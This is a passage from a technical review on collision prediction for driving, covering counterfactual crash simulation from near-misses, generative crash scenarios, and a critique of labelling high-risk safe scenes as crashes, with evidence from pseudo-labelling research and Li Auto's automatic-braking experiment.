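The mean warning of 6.0 seconds is less impressive than it looks. It is more than three times as long as the median for Nexar's trained human observers, possibly because the training pairs mark even the first moment of a dangerous sequence as riskier than any moment of safe driving. This rewards a model for raising its score as soon as the sequence begins. The team also timed each warning from the first moment the score crossed the threshold, even if the score later fell back below it, whereas Jiao and colleagues timed it from the last crossing before impact.

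Early warnings caused few false alarms in this test because the safe sequences were easy to recognize. For the 100-Car data, the team excluded any safe sequence with braking above 1.5 m/s², which is gentler than many ordinary stops at a traffic light. Nexar's negatives came from cameras that had detected a jolt, so they include many of the moments a predictor is most likely to mistake for an impending collision. Testing the ordered-pairs model on harmless hard braking would show how much of its six-second lead remains.

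## Turning near-misses into simulated crashes

A recording of a near-miss usually ends with someone braking or swerving in time, so it doesn't include the crash that would otherwise have followed. Researchers can work out that crash with a counterfactual simulation, in which they remove or delay the evasive manoeuvre from the recorded event. Developers mostly use the simulated crashes to test safety systems such as automatic emergency braking, but the simulated crashes could also help train a predictor.

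### Removing or delaying the reaction

Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s, 20 m apart, and the one in front brakes at 5 m/s² until it stops. The driver behind starts braking 1.7 s later, at 8 m/s². The front car needs 40 m to stop, so the car behind has 60 m in which to stop. It covers 34 m before the driver brakes and 25 m while braking, and stops 1 m from the front car.

To simulate a crash, an analyst keeps the front car's motion and changes only the car behind. If the rear driver never brakes, the gap after *t* seconds is 20 − 2.5*t*² metres, which reaches zero after 2.8 s. By then the front car has slowed to 5.9 m/s, so the impact speed, the difference between the two speeds, is 14.1 m/s.

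| Driver behind starts braking after | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 1.7 s (as recorded) | Stops 1 m short |
| 2.0 s | Impact at 6.3 m/s |
| 2.5 s | Impact at 11.4 m/s |
| Never | Impact at 14.1 m/s |

The analyst can then rerun the crash with a safety system switched on. Here, braking at 10 m/s² would prevent contact if it started within 2 s.

The hard part is deciding where to cut the recording. Olleja (2026) explains in *Driving Behavior and Safety Targets* that cutting too early produces an event with little connection to the real one, while cutting too late leaves some of the driver's own braking in the simulation. Analysts usually look for the start of the evasive manoeuvre and simulate the car continuing from there at a constant speed or acceleration.

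Simulating a range of reaction delays gives a crash probability instead of a single crash. In the example, the probability is the share of drivers who would take more than 1.75 s to brake. Olleja describes a study that simulated rear-end crashes using the lengths of drivers' glances away from the road in over 6,000 hours of driving. Drivers following only 0.7 s behind another car adjusted their glances enough to cut their estimated crash risk by about 25%, but their risk was still much higher than at longer gaps.

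Analysts can also replace the driver with a model. In another study in the thesis, the team did this with 38 SHRP 2 near-crashes in which a car cut in, using two driver models from a UN regulation on automated driving. Both models are meant to represent a competent and careful human. One braked 0.5 s later than the real drivers on average and crashed in three events where the real drivers had avoided a crash. The other braked 0.7 s earlier, often when the car cutting in had barely moved sideways.

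*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes how Waymo simulated the seconds after a human operator took control of one of its cars, to see what the automated system would have done if the operator had not intervened.

### Simulated crashes compared with real ones

All of this assumes that a near-miss with the evasive reaction removed resembles a real crash. Olleja, Bärgman and Lubbe (2022) tested this assumption for rear-end crashes in *Can non-crash naturalistic driving data be an alternative to crash data*. They built one set of simulated crashes from highD, a collection of drone videos of German motorways, and another from SHRP 2 near-crashes. They compared both with motorway crashes from GIDAS, a German project whose investigators reconstruct injury crashes in detail.

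For highD, the team selected pairs of vehicles no more than 5 s apart in which the leader braked at 2 m/s² or more. In both datasets, they held the follower's speed constant from the moment the leader's braking reached 1 m/s², as if the driver were asleep. They dropped 361 highD events because the follower left the 420 m of filmed road before reaching the leader. Of the 190 SHRP 2 near-crashes with complete data, they dropped 42 because the leader braked more than once, and another 17 because the vehicles did not collide even when the follower did not react.

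The team then tested two automatic braking systems on each set. The basic system brakes just before it would be too late. The other waits until the driver could no longer steer comfortably around the vehicle ahead, which should reduce unnecessary braking.

| | highD | SHRP 2 | GIDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original events | Ordinary driving | Near-crashes | Injury crashes |
| Location | German motorways | US roads of all types | German motorways |
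| Crashes compared | 378 | 131 | 134 |
| Initial speed difference of 10 km/h or less | 89% | 75% | 13% |
| Crashes left with basic system | 11 (3%) | 12 (9%) | 22 (16%) |
| Crashes left with later-braking system | 41 (11%) | 19.9 (15%) | 34 (25%) |

(The 19.9 is a weighted count. The SHRP 2 data lacked the cars' sideways positions, so the team averaged over positions from highD.)

Olleja and colleagues plot the impact speeds as curves and give no averages. Without automatic braking, both simulated sets had much lower impact speeds than the real crashes. In every set, automatic braking reduced the impact speeds of the crashes it did not prevent, but the simulated crashes were still milder than the real ones. A sleeping driver is close to the worst case, so a more realistic driver model would widen the gap. Olleja cites later work in which adding glances, sleepiness and weak braking roughly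 halved the mean Delta-V compared with a driver who never responds.

The main reason for the gap is that the simulations left out crashes in which the leader didn't brake, which made up more than half of the GIDAS crashes. Many of these were catch-up crashes, in which a fast car ran into one that was much slower or standing still. The team's method starts with a braking leader, so it can't produce them. The highD videos would have been a poor source for simulating catch-up crashes anyway, since most of the vehicles were following one another at similar speeds.

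Leaving out catch-up crashes makes automatic braking look better than it is. Braking at 10 m/s², a system needs 1.25 m to remove a speed difference of 5 m/s, but 45 m to remove one of 30 m/s. A developer who tested the basic system only on highD crashes would expect it to miss 3% of crashes, but it missed 16% of the real ones. The SHRP 2 figure of 9% is closer, and with so few crashes left, chance could explain the remaining difference.

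The near-crashes were more useful for comparing the two systems. The later-braking system left 1.7 times as many crashes as the basic one in the SHRP 2 set and 1.5 times as many in GIDAS, but 3.7 times as many in highD. Olleja and colleagues conclude that near-crashes may be useful for such comparisons, but still prefer real crash data.

They also found that real crashes and those built from near-crashes had similar times to collision, measured from the start of the leader's braking to impact. The highD crashes took much longer. But the real crashes in this comparison are only the 60 from GIDAS in which the leader braked at 1 m/s² or more, and the follower seems to have braked in all but about seven of them. That braking delayed the impact, whereas the simulated followers did not react. Without it, the real crashes would have happened sooner, so the near-crashes were probably less critical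 than the comparison suggests.

Only the comparison between highD and GIDAS keeps both the country and the type of road the same. The SHRP 2 comparison compares American driving, much of it slow, with German motorway crashes. At least one vehicle reached 60 km/h in only 42 of the 131 near-crashes. Some of the difference in impact speed must come from this mismatch, and some from GIDAS leaving out crashes without a suspected injury. A better test would compare American near-crashes with American crashes on the same kinds of road.

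The original near-crashes, with the driver's reaction left in, show how often a system would brake when the driver was about to avoid the crash anyway, which crash data can't show. The basic system braked in 28 of the 131 near-crashes and the later-braking system in about 25. In highD, each system braked in only four events, all in slow traffic jams.

### Video models that expect a safe ending

A world model is a generative AI model that predicts how a scene will develop. Given a camera image and a planned path for the car, a driving world model produces a video of what might happen next. If its training data included enough crashes, it could generate them without anyone specifying the physics.

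*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) argues that existing models learn from data in which dangerous situations almost always end safely. The drivers who record the data usually avoid a crash, so a model trained on it learns what follows danger almost entirely from cases that ended well. The same bias would affect a model trained on near-misses alone.

To correct it, the researchers trained a model on both ordinary driving and real accidents. The ordinary driving came mostly from nuScenes, a public dataset of city driving. The accidents came from MM-AU, a collection of dashcam videos, which supplied 6,194 crash clips and 1,745 clips of the calmer moments beforehand. During training, the researchers also gave extra weight to the parts of the image showing other road users, which are often small but matter most.

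The researchers tested it and two earlier models, Vista and GEM, on 100 other accidents involving the camera car. Each model received one image and the path the car actually took, but nothing about what the other road users would do. When the simulations started half a second before impact, the new model generated a collision in 86% of cases, compared with 9% for Vista and 12% for GEM. The earlier models often made the camera car leave its given path or kept the gap between the vehicles from closing, and sometimes they made the other vehicle vanish.

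A model that always predicted a collision would score 100% on this test, so the researchers also tested the models on ordinary driving. The new model generated false collisions in 8% of 50 calm MM-AU clips, compared with 2% for the earlier models. On 100 nuScenes clips, no model did so in more than 1%. These results show that the new model hasn't merely learned to associate dashcam footage with crashes.

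But neither set was chosen to contain near-misses, which are the hardest cases to tell from crashes. A single image doesn't show how fast another vehicle is moving, so the model may partly be recognising what a scene looks like just before impact. If so, it could also predict a collision in many scenes where the driver avoided one. The closest thing to a test of this used a pedestrian dummy crossing in front of a research van. The model had to choose between braking and continuing, and it chose correctly in all 30 images taken after the dummy started to cross and in 27 of the 30 taken before. In all three mistakes, it chose to brake in the last image before the crossing began.

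People judged whether each generated video contained a collision, without knowing which model had made it. The researchers measured visual realism with three scores that compare statistical features of generated and real videos, and the new model did about as well as the earlier ones or better. But they calculated those scores only for ordinary driving, not crashes, and they didn't compare impact speeds or the mix of crash types with real data. The model is therefore much better than earlier ones at predicting that a crash will happen, but there is little evidence that its crashes are physically accurate.

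### Using real crashes as templates

CrashSim generates the movements of vehicles instead of video, and uses recorded crashes as a guide. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors*, used it to build nuCrash, a dataset of over 4,000 crashes and near-crashes. It turns an ordinary nuScenes scene into a dangerous one as follows:

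1. A vision-language model, which can interpret images and text, looks at the scene from above. It picks a vehicle that could plausibly come into conflict with the test car, taking into account how common each crash type is in NHTSA's statistics.
2. The program searches a library of reconstructed SHRP 2 crashes and near-crashes for a similar event. The reconstructions come from Jiao and colleagues' work on GSSM.
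3. It takes six seconds of one vehicle's motion from that event, as changes in distance and direction every half second, and applies them to the chosen vehicle.
4. A generative model trained on nuScenes produces the movements of all the surrounding traffic. The program steers the chosen vehicle towards the borrowed motion and the timing of its emergency response, and penalises unrealistic behaviour such as leaving the road.

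The test car follows its recorded path while the program builds the scenario, so it too behaves like a driver who never reacts. Researchers can later have the driving software they want to test control the car instead.

Real crashes influence both how an event unfolds and how often each type occurs. The first effect shows in the emergency response, which took up 22% of the generated sequences with the library and 12% without it, compared with 32% in real crashes. Two earlier generators often had the other vehicle speed up into the collision with hardly any emergency response. Peng and colleagues also compared braking, reaction times and the part of the car that was hit.

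They compared the mix of crashes using total variation distance, the share of crashes that would have to change category for two distributions to match. Across five broad categories, the distance was 9% with the vision-language model and 28% without it. CrashSim still produced too many lane-change crashes, because nuScenes has many cars in adjacent lanes. As with highD, the ordinary driving used as a starting point affected which crashes resulted.

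These scores are partly circular because the program uses the NHTSA statistics and timing from real events to generate its scenarios, and the researchers then check those scenarios against real crash types and check their timing. A stronger test would compare the scenarios with crashes that weren't used to generate them. The library may also contain far more near-crashes than crashes, as Jiao and colleagues' test set did, so many of the borrowed responses could come from drivers who avoided a crash.

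The researchers ran five driving programs on both datasets. On a normalised scale, the gap between the best and worst was 0.08 on nuScenes and 0.58 on nuCrash. nuCrash separates the programs better, which is useful for finding weaknesses, but it doesn't show how often each would crash on real roads. The researchers have not yet used nuCrash for training. They also don't report how its impact speeds compare with real ones. Olleja says this omission is common, citing a review that found almost no studies checking the impact speed or injury risk of crashes generated with driver models.

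### Crashes that seldom begin as near-misses

Removing a reaction works best when an alert driver and an inattentive one would get into the same situation and act differently only in the last second or two. It can then supply the missing cases in which nobody braked, along with the speed and force of the impact. But many crashes start in situations that an alert driver deals with much earlier.

A driver travelling at 30 m/s towards a stationary queue 200 m ahead can stop by braking immediately at a gentle 2.25 m/s², and nobody would record a near-miss. Waiting 3.7 s raises the required deceleration to 5 m/s², and waiting 4.8 s raises it to 8 m/s², about the limit of many drivers' emergency braking. Only drivers who start braking between those two times, a window of about one second, have an obvious near-miss. Those who start earlier make an ordinary stop, and those who start later crash.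 A driver who has fallen asleep is likely to miss the window.

An analyst could create the missing catch-up crashes by removing the gentle braking from ordinary stops. Olleja thinks recordings of the ends of traffic jams would be valuable for this. But removing the braking would turn every approach to a queue into a crash, so the number of simulated crashes would not measure how often real drivers fail to respond. That rate has to come from crash records or from studies of sleep and distraction.

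Some rear-end crashes happen because the driver behind accelerates. Wu, Flannagan and colleagues (2024), in *Model-Based Generation of Representative Rear-End Crash Scenarios Across the Full Severity Range*, combined American and German data and weighted them to represent US rear-end crashes of every severity. In 9.2% of these crashes, the driver behind accelerated abnormally. In all of those, both vehicles were stationary five seconds before impact. A simulation that keeps the car behind at constant speed can't reproduce such a crash, because a stationary car would never move. Wu and colleagues' driver model allowed for abnormal acceleration, but not as aggressive as that of some real drivers.

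In other crashes the driver reacts normally but the car can't stop in time. If the road in the first example were wet and neither car could brake harder than 5 m/s², the same driver, braking after the same 1.7 s, would hit the car in front at 8.5 m/s. To simulate that crash, the analyst would have to keep the driver's reaction and reduce the grip.

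## Adding scenes that the model itself rates as dangerous

Turning a near-miss into a simulated crash takes a driver model and many assumptions about what would have happened. In the appendices to *Simulating the Unseen*, Li, Cao and colleagues propose a simpler way to get more positive examples. A developer leaves the recorded scenes as they are, estimates each one's crash probability with a model, and adds the crash-free scenes with high estimates to the crashes. They argue that this sharply reduces the error of a crash estimate without waiting for more crashes. Because theirs is a position paper, they support the idea with a derivation rather than an experiment.

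### The derivation

The derivation starts from the probability of a crash in a single moment of driving, which Li, Cao and colleagues put at between one in a billion and one in a million. If the average probability is *p* and a record holds *N* moments, then by the 1/√*n* rule any estimate of *p* has a relative error of at least about 1/√(*Np*).

Sensors also miss much of what decides the outcome. The paper describes a scene *Z* by its measurable movements, its environment (such as weather and road surface) and the state of the people in it (such as their attention). Sensors usually capture the movements well, but the environment and people's state only partly. Two scenes with the same speeds and gaps can end differently because one driver was watching the road and the other wasn't, so even a perfect model of the movements could give only the probability of a crash.

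Some safe moments nevertheless came with a high probability of a crash, and the proposal is to count them too. A safe moment joins the positives if

*P*(crash | *Z*) > *τ*,

where *τ* is a threshold that the developer chooses. If such moments make up a share *α* of the record, the share of positives rises from *p* to *p* + *α*. The relative error then supposedly falls from 1/√(*Np*) to 1/√(*N*(*p* + *α*)). Li, Cao and colleagues take *α* to be much larger than *p*, which makes the fall a large one.

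They give no value for *τ* and no method for finding the probability. Their condition uses the true probability given everything about the scene, including the driver's attention, and nobody knows that probability. A developer would have to use a model's estimate from sensor data, so each added scene would carry a pseudo-label, a training label that comes from a model rather than from observation.

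### A billion moments of driving

Take a record of a billion moments with 100 crashes, so that *p* is one in 10 million. Suppose the model flags 10,000 of the safe moments and half of the crashes (the numbers are invented):

| | Crashes | Safe moments |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50 | 10,000 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 999,989,900 |

The formula gives a relative error of 1/√100, or 10%, with crashes alone. Adding the flagged safe moments raises the number of positives to 10,100 and lowers the calculated error to 1/√10,100, or about 1%.

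But the 1% is the error in *p* + *α*, which is 101 times as large as *p*. Subtracting the 10,000 safe moments to get back to crashes leaves the original 100 crashes with their 10% error. An error of 1% in 10,100 is about 100 events, as many as there were crashes. Multiplying the 10,100 by the share of positives that were crashes doesn't help either, because that share comes from the same 100 crashes.

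Lowering *τ* makes the problem easier to see:

| Safe moments flagged | Positives | Error by the formula | Error in the crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 10,100 | 1% | 10% |
| 1 million | 1,000,100 | 0.1% | 10% |
| All of them | 1 billion | 0.003% | 10% |

In the last row *τ* is zero, so every moment counts as a positive, whether or not it ended in a crash. The formula is an approximation for rare events, and the exact version gives an error of zero in this case. But a label that is the same for every moment can't help predict crashes.

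The formula also does not depend on how good the model is, so picking 10,000 safe moments at random would reduce the stated error by just as much.

### How dangerous the added scenes can be

If the probabilities are right, most of the added scenes can't have come very close to a crash, although "high-risk" suggests that they did. Among moments with a crash probability above *τ*, there are on average fewer than (1 − *τ*)/*τ* safe ones for each crash, so *α* must be smaller than *p*(1 − *τ*)/*τ*.

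| Threshold *τ* | Most safe scenes it can add per crash |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 1% | 99 |
| 0.1% | 999 |

A developer who wants 100 extra scenes per crash therefore needs a threshold below 1%. A strict threshold of 50% would add at most about 100 scenes to the 100 crashes, and even the formula's own error would fall only to 7%.

A developer can use this limit to quickly check a model's probabilities. In the example, 50 of the 10,050 flagged moments, or about 0.5%, ended in a crash. If the developer had set *τ* at 10%, the model's estimates for those moments would average at least 20 times the actual crash rate.

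### What the model learns from the added labels

A developer who wants a collision predictor cares less about estimating *p* than about having more positives to train on, but the added labels can badly distort the predictions. Only 0.5% of the flagged moments end in a crash, yet all of them are labeled "crash". A model trained on yes-or-no labels learns the share of positives among scenes it can't tell apart, so it would predict a crash probability close to 100% for these scenes, about 200 times too high. Its predictions over the whole record would add up to about 10,100 crashes.

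Compared with what happened, the new labels are wrong 10,000 times, whereas labelling every moment as safe would have been wrong only 100 times.

The new labels add little even for a warning system that only has to rank dangerous moments above safe ones, where inflated probabilities wouldn't matter. The model flagged these moments because it already ranked them at the top. The labels also erase distinctions within the group. A scene with a 5% chance of a crash and one with a 0.1% chance may both have passed the threshold, and both now have the same label.

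The augmentation most affects the 50 crashes that the model missed, which fall from half of the positives to 0.5%. This matters because developers usually rebalance their training data. For BADAS-2.0, Goldshmidt and colleagues sampled two negatives for every positive. At that ratio, missed crashes would make up one in six training examples before the augmentation and about one in 600 afterwards.

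A model with unlimited capacity, trained without rebalancing, could still learn from those 50 crashes, since their labels haven't changed. A real network has limited capacity, so it fits the most common kinds of training example at the expense of rarer ones. If the model missed those crashes because it underrates, say, the danger of drivers drifting off an empty road, the augmentation adds 10,000 examples of other kinds of scene and makes those crashes a smaller share of the training data.

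Repeating the procedure could make matters worse. Suppose *τ* is 0.1%. The first round gives the flagged scenes labels of 1. If the retrained model can't distinguish between the scenes in some group, and more than 0.1% of them were flagged, it will score the whole group above 0.1%. The second round would then flag the ordinary scenes in that group as well.

### Averaging probabilities instead of counting crashes

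There is a sound idea underneath the proposal. If we knew the true crash probability of every moment, we could average those probabilities instead of counting crashes, and the average would be more precise. Whether a given dangerous moment ends in a crash is partly luck, and counting crashes includes that luck in the estimate. With *Y* equal to 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, its variance splits into two parts:

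Var(*Y*) = E[Var(*Y* | *Z*)] + Var(*P*(crash | *Z*)).

The first part is luck, and the second is the real difference in danger between moments. Averaging true probabilities removes the first part. In the example, suppose we knew that a flagged moment has a crash probability of 0.5% and any other moment has a probability of 5 in 100 million. The relative error in the crash rate would fall from 10% to 0.5%, which is even lower than the formula gives, and we wouldn't have to treat any safe scene as a crash.

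The difficulty is that we need to know the 0.5%. If we estimate it from this record, the estimate is based on 50 crashes and has an error of 14%. The estimate for the other moments is also based on 50 crashes and has the same error, so together they give an error of 10% again.

An outside source could do better. For example, an analyst could simulate the flagged scenes with reaction times measured in other studies. But even perfect knowledge of the flagged scenes would reduce the error only from 10% to 7%, because the simulations would leave out the 50 crashes that the model missed, and those still have to be counted.

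A wrong probability is also harder to notice than a small sample. If the outside source gave 1% instead of 0.5%, the estimate would be about 150 crashes instead of 100, but the calculated error would be only about 5%.

The equivalent in training is to label each scene with its estimated probability of a crash instead of a 1. *RiskProp* (2026) does something like this for dashcam videos. Most earlier work labelled every frame of an accident video 1, even the first, when nothing had yet gone wrong. *RiskProp* gives early frames intermediate values by spreading risk backwards from the collision, so each value is based on a crash that happened. A scene selected by the model has no such crash. If its label is the model's own estimate, the label matches what the model already predicts, so training on it changes little.

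### The safeguards

Li, Cao and colleagues want to check their data against real crashes, mainly when the scenes come from a generative model or a simulator. Their formula includes none of these checks, and they report no results from them.

They would discard generated scenes until the dataset matches reality on a measure such as yearly crashes per vehicle-kilometre. This would catch the most obvious fault in the example, where the dataset has 10,100 "crashes" instead of 100. But the total can be right while the mix is wrong. Scaling all the positives down by a factor of 101 gives 99.5 crashes of the flagged kind and 0.5 of the other, when there were 50 of each. The rate would have to match separately for each kind of crash, and the rarest kinds have the fewest real crashes to match against.

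A second check compares the areas that a surrogate safety measure identifies as dangerous with historical crash hotspots. This is probably the most useful check for finding blind spots, because the crash records don't depend on the model. If most of the 50 missed crashes happened on rural bends, a map of flagged scenes would be blank in places where the crash map was not. The check would work less well if the missed crashes involved drowsy drivers all over the network. Both maps would also tend to highlight places with heavy traffic, so they could match well even if the model had blind spots.

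They also propose an index of how closely simulations that start from real crash scenarios reproduce the outcomes of observed crashes. The index could show, for example, that the simulated impacts are too gentle. But because these simulations start from crash scenarios, the index can't show whether the flagged safe scenes had a crash probability of 0.5% or 0.005%.

The team would balance these checks and the realism of the simulation by searching until no measure can improve without another getting worse. This is a sensible way to choose between versions of a simulator, but it doesn't guarantee that the chosen version is good enough on any measure.

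### Experience with pseudo-labels

Machine-learning researchers have studied self-training, in which a model learns from its own labels, since the 1960s. Most of the recent evidence comes from image classification, where self-training sometimes works very well.

*Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) examined confirmation bias, the best-known failure of pseudo-labelling, in which a model labels some examples wrongly, trains on those labels, and becomes more confident in the same mistakes. The experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 4,000 true labels and pseudo-labels for the rest. Simple pseudo-labelling gave an error rate of 11.4%. Training on blends of two images and their labels, which makes a network less confident, reduced this to 7.2%.

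With only 500 true labels, blending was not enough, and the error rate was 32.1%. A batch of 100 training images contained one true label on average. In the billion-moment example, real crashes would be about as rare among the positives, at one in 101. To address this scarcity, the team put a minimum number of truly labelled images in every batch.

Modern image models start with far more knowledge, but they can still mislead themselves. Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, took two large pretrained models, CLIP and DINOv2, and adapted each by two methods that change only a small part of the network. These are the average accuracies over six tasks, each at two levels of labelling:

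| Model and method | True labels only | Its own pseudo-labels | Pseudo-labels pooled from all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, LoRA | 55.7% | 54.7% | 60.5% |
| CLIP, AdaptFormer | 55.6% | 56.7% | 61.0% |
| DINOv2, LoRA | 56.0% | 52.9% | 61.2% |
| DINOv2, AdaptFormer | 51.6% | 52.5% | 61.5% |

A model's own labels helped slightly in two cases and hurt in two, while pooled labels helped in all four. Different models make different mistakes, so pooling cancels some of them. Pooling would presumably help less for crash prediction if every model had learned from the same 100 crashes, because the models would make many of the same mistakes.

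One of the six tasks was to sort road images into four classes by depth. With five labelled images per class, DINOv2 with LoRA started at 46.7% and fell to 33.2% after training on its own labels. With ten per class, it rose from 71.7% to 77.8%. The other tasks didn't all follow this pattern, but it is what one would expect if self-training amplifies the model's existing predictions. Pooling wasn't always better either, and with ten images per class it lowered the score from 71.7% to 63.7%.

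Zhang and colleagues kept every pseudo-label because they found the usual confidence threshold hard to set. A high threshold leaves few examples to learn from, a low one lets in errors, and the best value can change from one round to the next.

A threshold also affects which kinds of examples enter the training set. In *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification* (2026), the confident pseudo-labels were much more accurate than the rejected ones, but they included too many clear skies and too few mixed clouds. The model's accuracy hardly improved, mainly because the selected examples added little to what it had already learned. A crash predictor that selects scenes by its own risk score could easily add too many scenes it already predicts well, such as cars braking hard directly ahead.

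*Sampling Control for Imbalanced Calibration in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2025) describes how a classifier with few labelled examples of some classes favours the common ones, which makes its pseudo-labels imbalanced too. *CoVar* (2026) notes that selecting pseudo-labels by confidence can exclude examples of rare classes even when the model has labelled them correctly.

*CReST* (2021) found that when a model does assign a rare class, it is usually right, so adding more of those labels made the model less biased towards common classes. This offers only some encouragement for adding scenes that the model rates as dangerous. Crashes are also rare, but a scene with a 0.5% chance of a crash has no correct yes-or-no label before the outcome, whereas a photograph of a rare animal does have a correct label. "Crash" would be the wrong label for 199 out of 200 such scenes.

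The theory of self-training points to the same difference. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) gives a theorem on when a student model will outperform the model that labelled its data. Among other things, the original labels must be reasonably accurate, and the best possible classifier must make hardly any errors and give the same answer when an input changes slightly. Crash prediction doesn't meet the requirement about errors because, as Li, Cao and colleagues point out, the outcome depends on things that the sensors don't record. The theorem fits better when predicting whether a car needs to brake hard *now*, since speeds and distances largely determine that.

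Training a model on its own predictions over repeated rounds can also increase its error. Wu, Yang and Sun (2026), in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, analysed a linear model trained this way on fresh data. Early rounds remove noise left over from the original labels, but later rounds also remove real patterns, so the error can fall at first and then rise.

Self-training erases weak patterns first. In their formula, the strength *s* of a pattern is how much the inputs vary along it, compared with 1 for an ordinary direction. If the model has twice as many parameters as examples, each fit keeps a fraction *s*/(*s* + 1) of the pattern. After the first fit and five rounds of self-training, a pattern of strength 50 keeps 89% of its original size, while one of strength 2 keeps only 9%. A crash predictor is much more complicated than a linear model, but a rare type of scene is likely to be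 a weak pattern in this sense.

### The closest experiments

No published experiment seems to have added safe scenes that the model rates above a risk threshold to the training crashes and then tested the model on held-out crashes. Several are similar in some respects.

*Predicting Driver's Perceived Risk* (2025) uses the same basic loop. The researchers used drivers' risk ratings as true labels only where the ratings were consistent enough. A model then labelled the remaining moments, and the researchers added its high-confidence labels to the training data over several rounds. But the model was trained to predict how dangerous a situation felt, so the result is not direct evidence about predicting crashes.

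Nexar started the same way, using BADAS-1.0 to find risky clips, but people decided the labels. When reviewers rejected a clip that the model had confidently rated as dangerous, Goldshmidt and colleagues kept it as a negative, whereas the proposal would have made it a positive.

The team's separate search for rare situations could find the kinds of events that the model often failed to predict. On the benchmark of such situations, BADAS-1.0 predicted only 66% of animal events and 69% of those in the infrastructure group, so a search by its scores would presumably have missed many similar clips. BADAS-2.0 predicted 79% of the animal events and 91% of the infrastructure group.

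The largest experiment comes from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. In *Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained a network to decide when a car should brake automatically. They used about a million labelled windows of driving, cut from 10,000 events, and up to a billion unlabelled windows from customers' cars. A teacher model estimated the probability that the car should brake in each unlabelled window, and a student model learned from these estimates.

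The team replayed 2,000 recorded accidents and 6,000 safe but misleading situations. The collision score below is 100 if the system avoids every crash, with partial credit for slowing the car before impact. The last column is calculated from the published comfort score and is an average over all the safe situations. Each version that used pseudo-labels had 100 million unlabelled windows.

| System | Collision score | Speed lost to needless braking |
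|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 47.5 | 3.8% |
| True labels only | 47.9 | 7.3% |
| Plain self-training | 58.8 | 10.8% |
| Self-training with feedback | 62.4 | 18.3% |
| Full method | 67.8 | 2.3% |

Plain self-training clearly helped with real accidents, which supports learning from model-labelled scenes. But it also increased needless braking by almost half, as one would expect if the model had learned to rate harmless scenes as dangerous.

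The feedback version was meant to correct this by adjusting the teacher according to how well the student then did on the true labels. But needless braking got much worse, and Wang and colleagues give a plausible explanation. A fifth of the labelled windows required braking, but almost none of the unlabelled ones did, so the teacher could improve its results on the labelled data by rating too many unlabelled windows as dangerous. Ambiguous labels close to the moment of braking added to the problem.

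To measure the effect, they counted windows that the teacher confidently rated as dangerous although the time to collision was over 10 seconds. There were about 6,000 such windows per 100 million with true labels only, and about 22,000 with feedback. *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports a similar problem outside driving. Correcting pseudo-labels through feedback did not improve a model on its own and could make it worse, but it worked well when combined with a better way of selecting examples.

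The full method discards any pseudo-label that contradicts the time to collision in this way, and penalises the teacher for producing it. It also treats about 70,000 hard-to-fit labelled windows as unlabelled. Contradictions fell to about 1,000 per 100 million, and needless braking fell below the level of the hand-written rules. With these corrections, feedback became useful, and removing it made both scores worse.

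The time-to-collision check works because it doesn't depend on the teacher model's ratings. However, it can only overrule danger ratings for obviously safe scenes, so it doesn't help find dangers that the teacher missed.

The experiment also differs from the proposal in ways that probably made it easier. The teacher labelled the whole range of driving, including safe moments, and supplied probabilities instead of marking every scene above a threshold as a crash. The labels described the need to brake, which the measured movements largely determine.

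Li Auto then equipped hundreds of thousands of cars with the version trained on a billion windows, and they drove more than a billion kilometres in six months. Over the first 10 million kilometres the system only logged its decisions, and reviewers judged more than 100 of them correct for each false one. That ratio leaves out the dangers the system missed. Once the system could brake, the distance driven per accident was 35% longer than with hand-written rules alone, or about 26% fewer accidents per kilometre. The company doesn't publish the accident counts. It also compared the new system only with the rules, not with a network trained only on true labels, so the fleet results don't show how much of the improvement came from the pseudo-labels.

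## Correcting the selection and testing on real crashes

In Li Auto's experiment, needless braking fell only in the version that checked the model's labels against time to collision, a quantity that doesn't depend on the model. Developers can also use a measure that is independent of the model earlier, when they choose which near-misses to train on.

### Choosing near-misses without the model

Selecting a predictor's training data by its own scores will tend to leave out the kinds of near-miss it scores too low. A kinematic rule could find these near-misses regardless of their scores, for example by flagging any car whose projected path leaves the road within a second.

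Kinematic rules are easy to apply and repeatable, but a predictor can learn only the rule, as with the K-Risk grades. *Two-dimensional ETTC–labeled longitudinal and lateral conflicts for interpretable real-time crash risk prediction* describes a model for motorway exits whose positive examples are conflicts. Crash records are sparse, arrive late and often give the wrong time, which are good reasons to avoid them, but the model would still need a separate test on crashes.

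Human reviewers can use information that the predictor lacks, such as a driver's glance at a phone. They should not see the model's score, which could sway them. At least two reviewers should judge each event, because McClafferty and Walker's trained raters often disagreed.

Insurance claims record contact, so they supply crashes that the triggers missed but not near-misses. A developer can look up the video from just before each claimed crash, whether or not the crash set off a trigger. The developer can also use claims to estimate how many crashes a trigger misses. If a trigger flagged 40 of the 50 crashes in a fleet's claims, it catches about 80% of crashes serious enough to claim for. Claims don't include small bumps that owners pay for themselves.

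### Weighting near-misses by crash probability

Li, Cao and colleagues would give each selected scene the same label as a crash. A better label is the probability *w* that such an event ends in a crash. The usual training penalty for a prediction *q* is then

−*w* log *q* − (1 − *w*) log(1 − *q*),

which is lowest when *q* equals *w*. With a label of 1, it is lowest when the model predicts a certain crash. Software that accepts only yes-or-no labels can do the same thing by including each event twice, as a crash with weight *w* and as a safe event with weight 1 − *w*.

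The weights have to come from a source outside the model, such as the crash-to-near-crash ratio for each kind of event. The 100-Car study recorded 51 crashes and 654 near-crashes on dry roads, so 7.2% of these events were crashes, compared with 12% on wet roads.

Giving all 705 events, crashes included, a label of 0.072 keeps the total at the 51 dry-road crashes. If those crashes kept a label of 1 and each near-crash got 0.072, the labels would add up to 98 because crashes would be counted twice. The total of 51 is no more precise than before, but the model can now use all 705 events to learn where danger arises, and needs the 51 crashes only to estimate how often it ends in contact.

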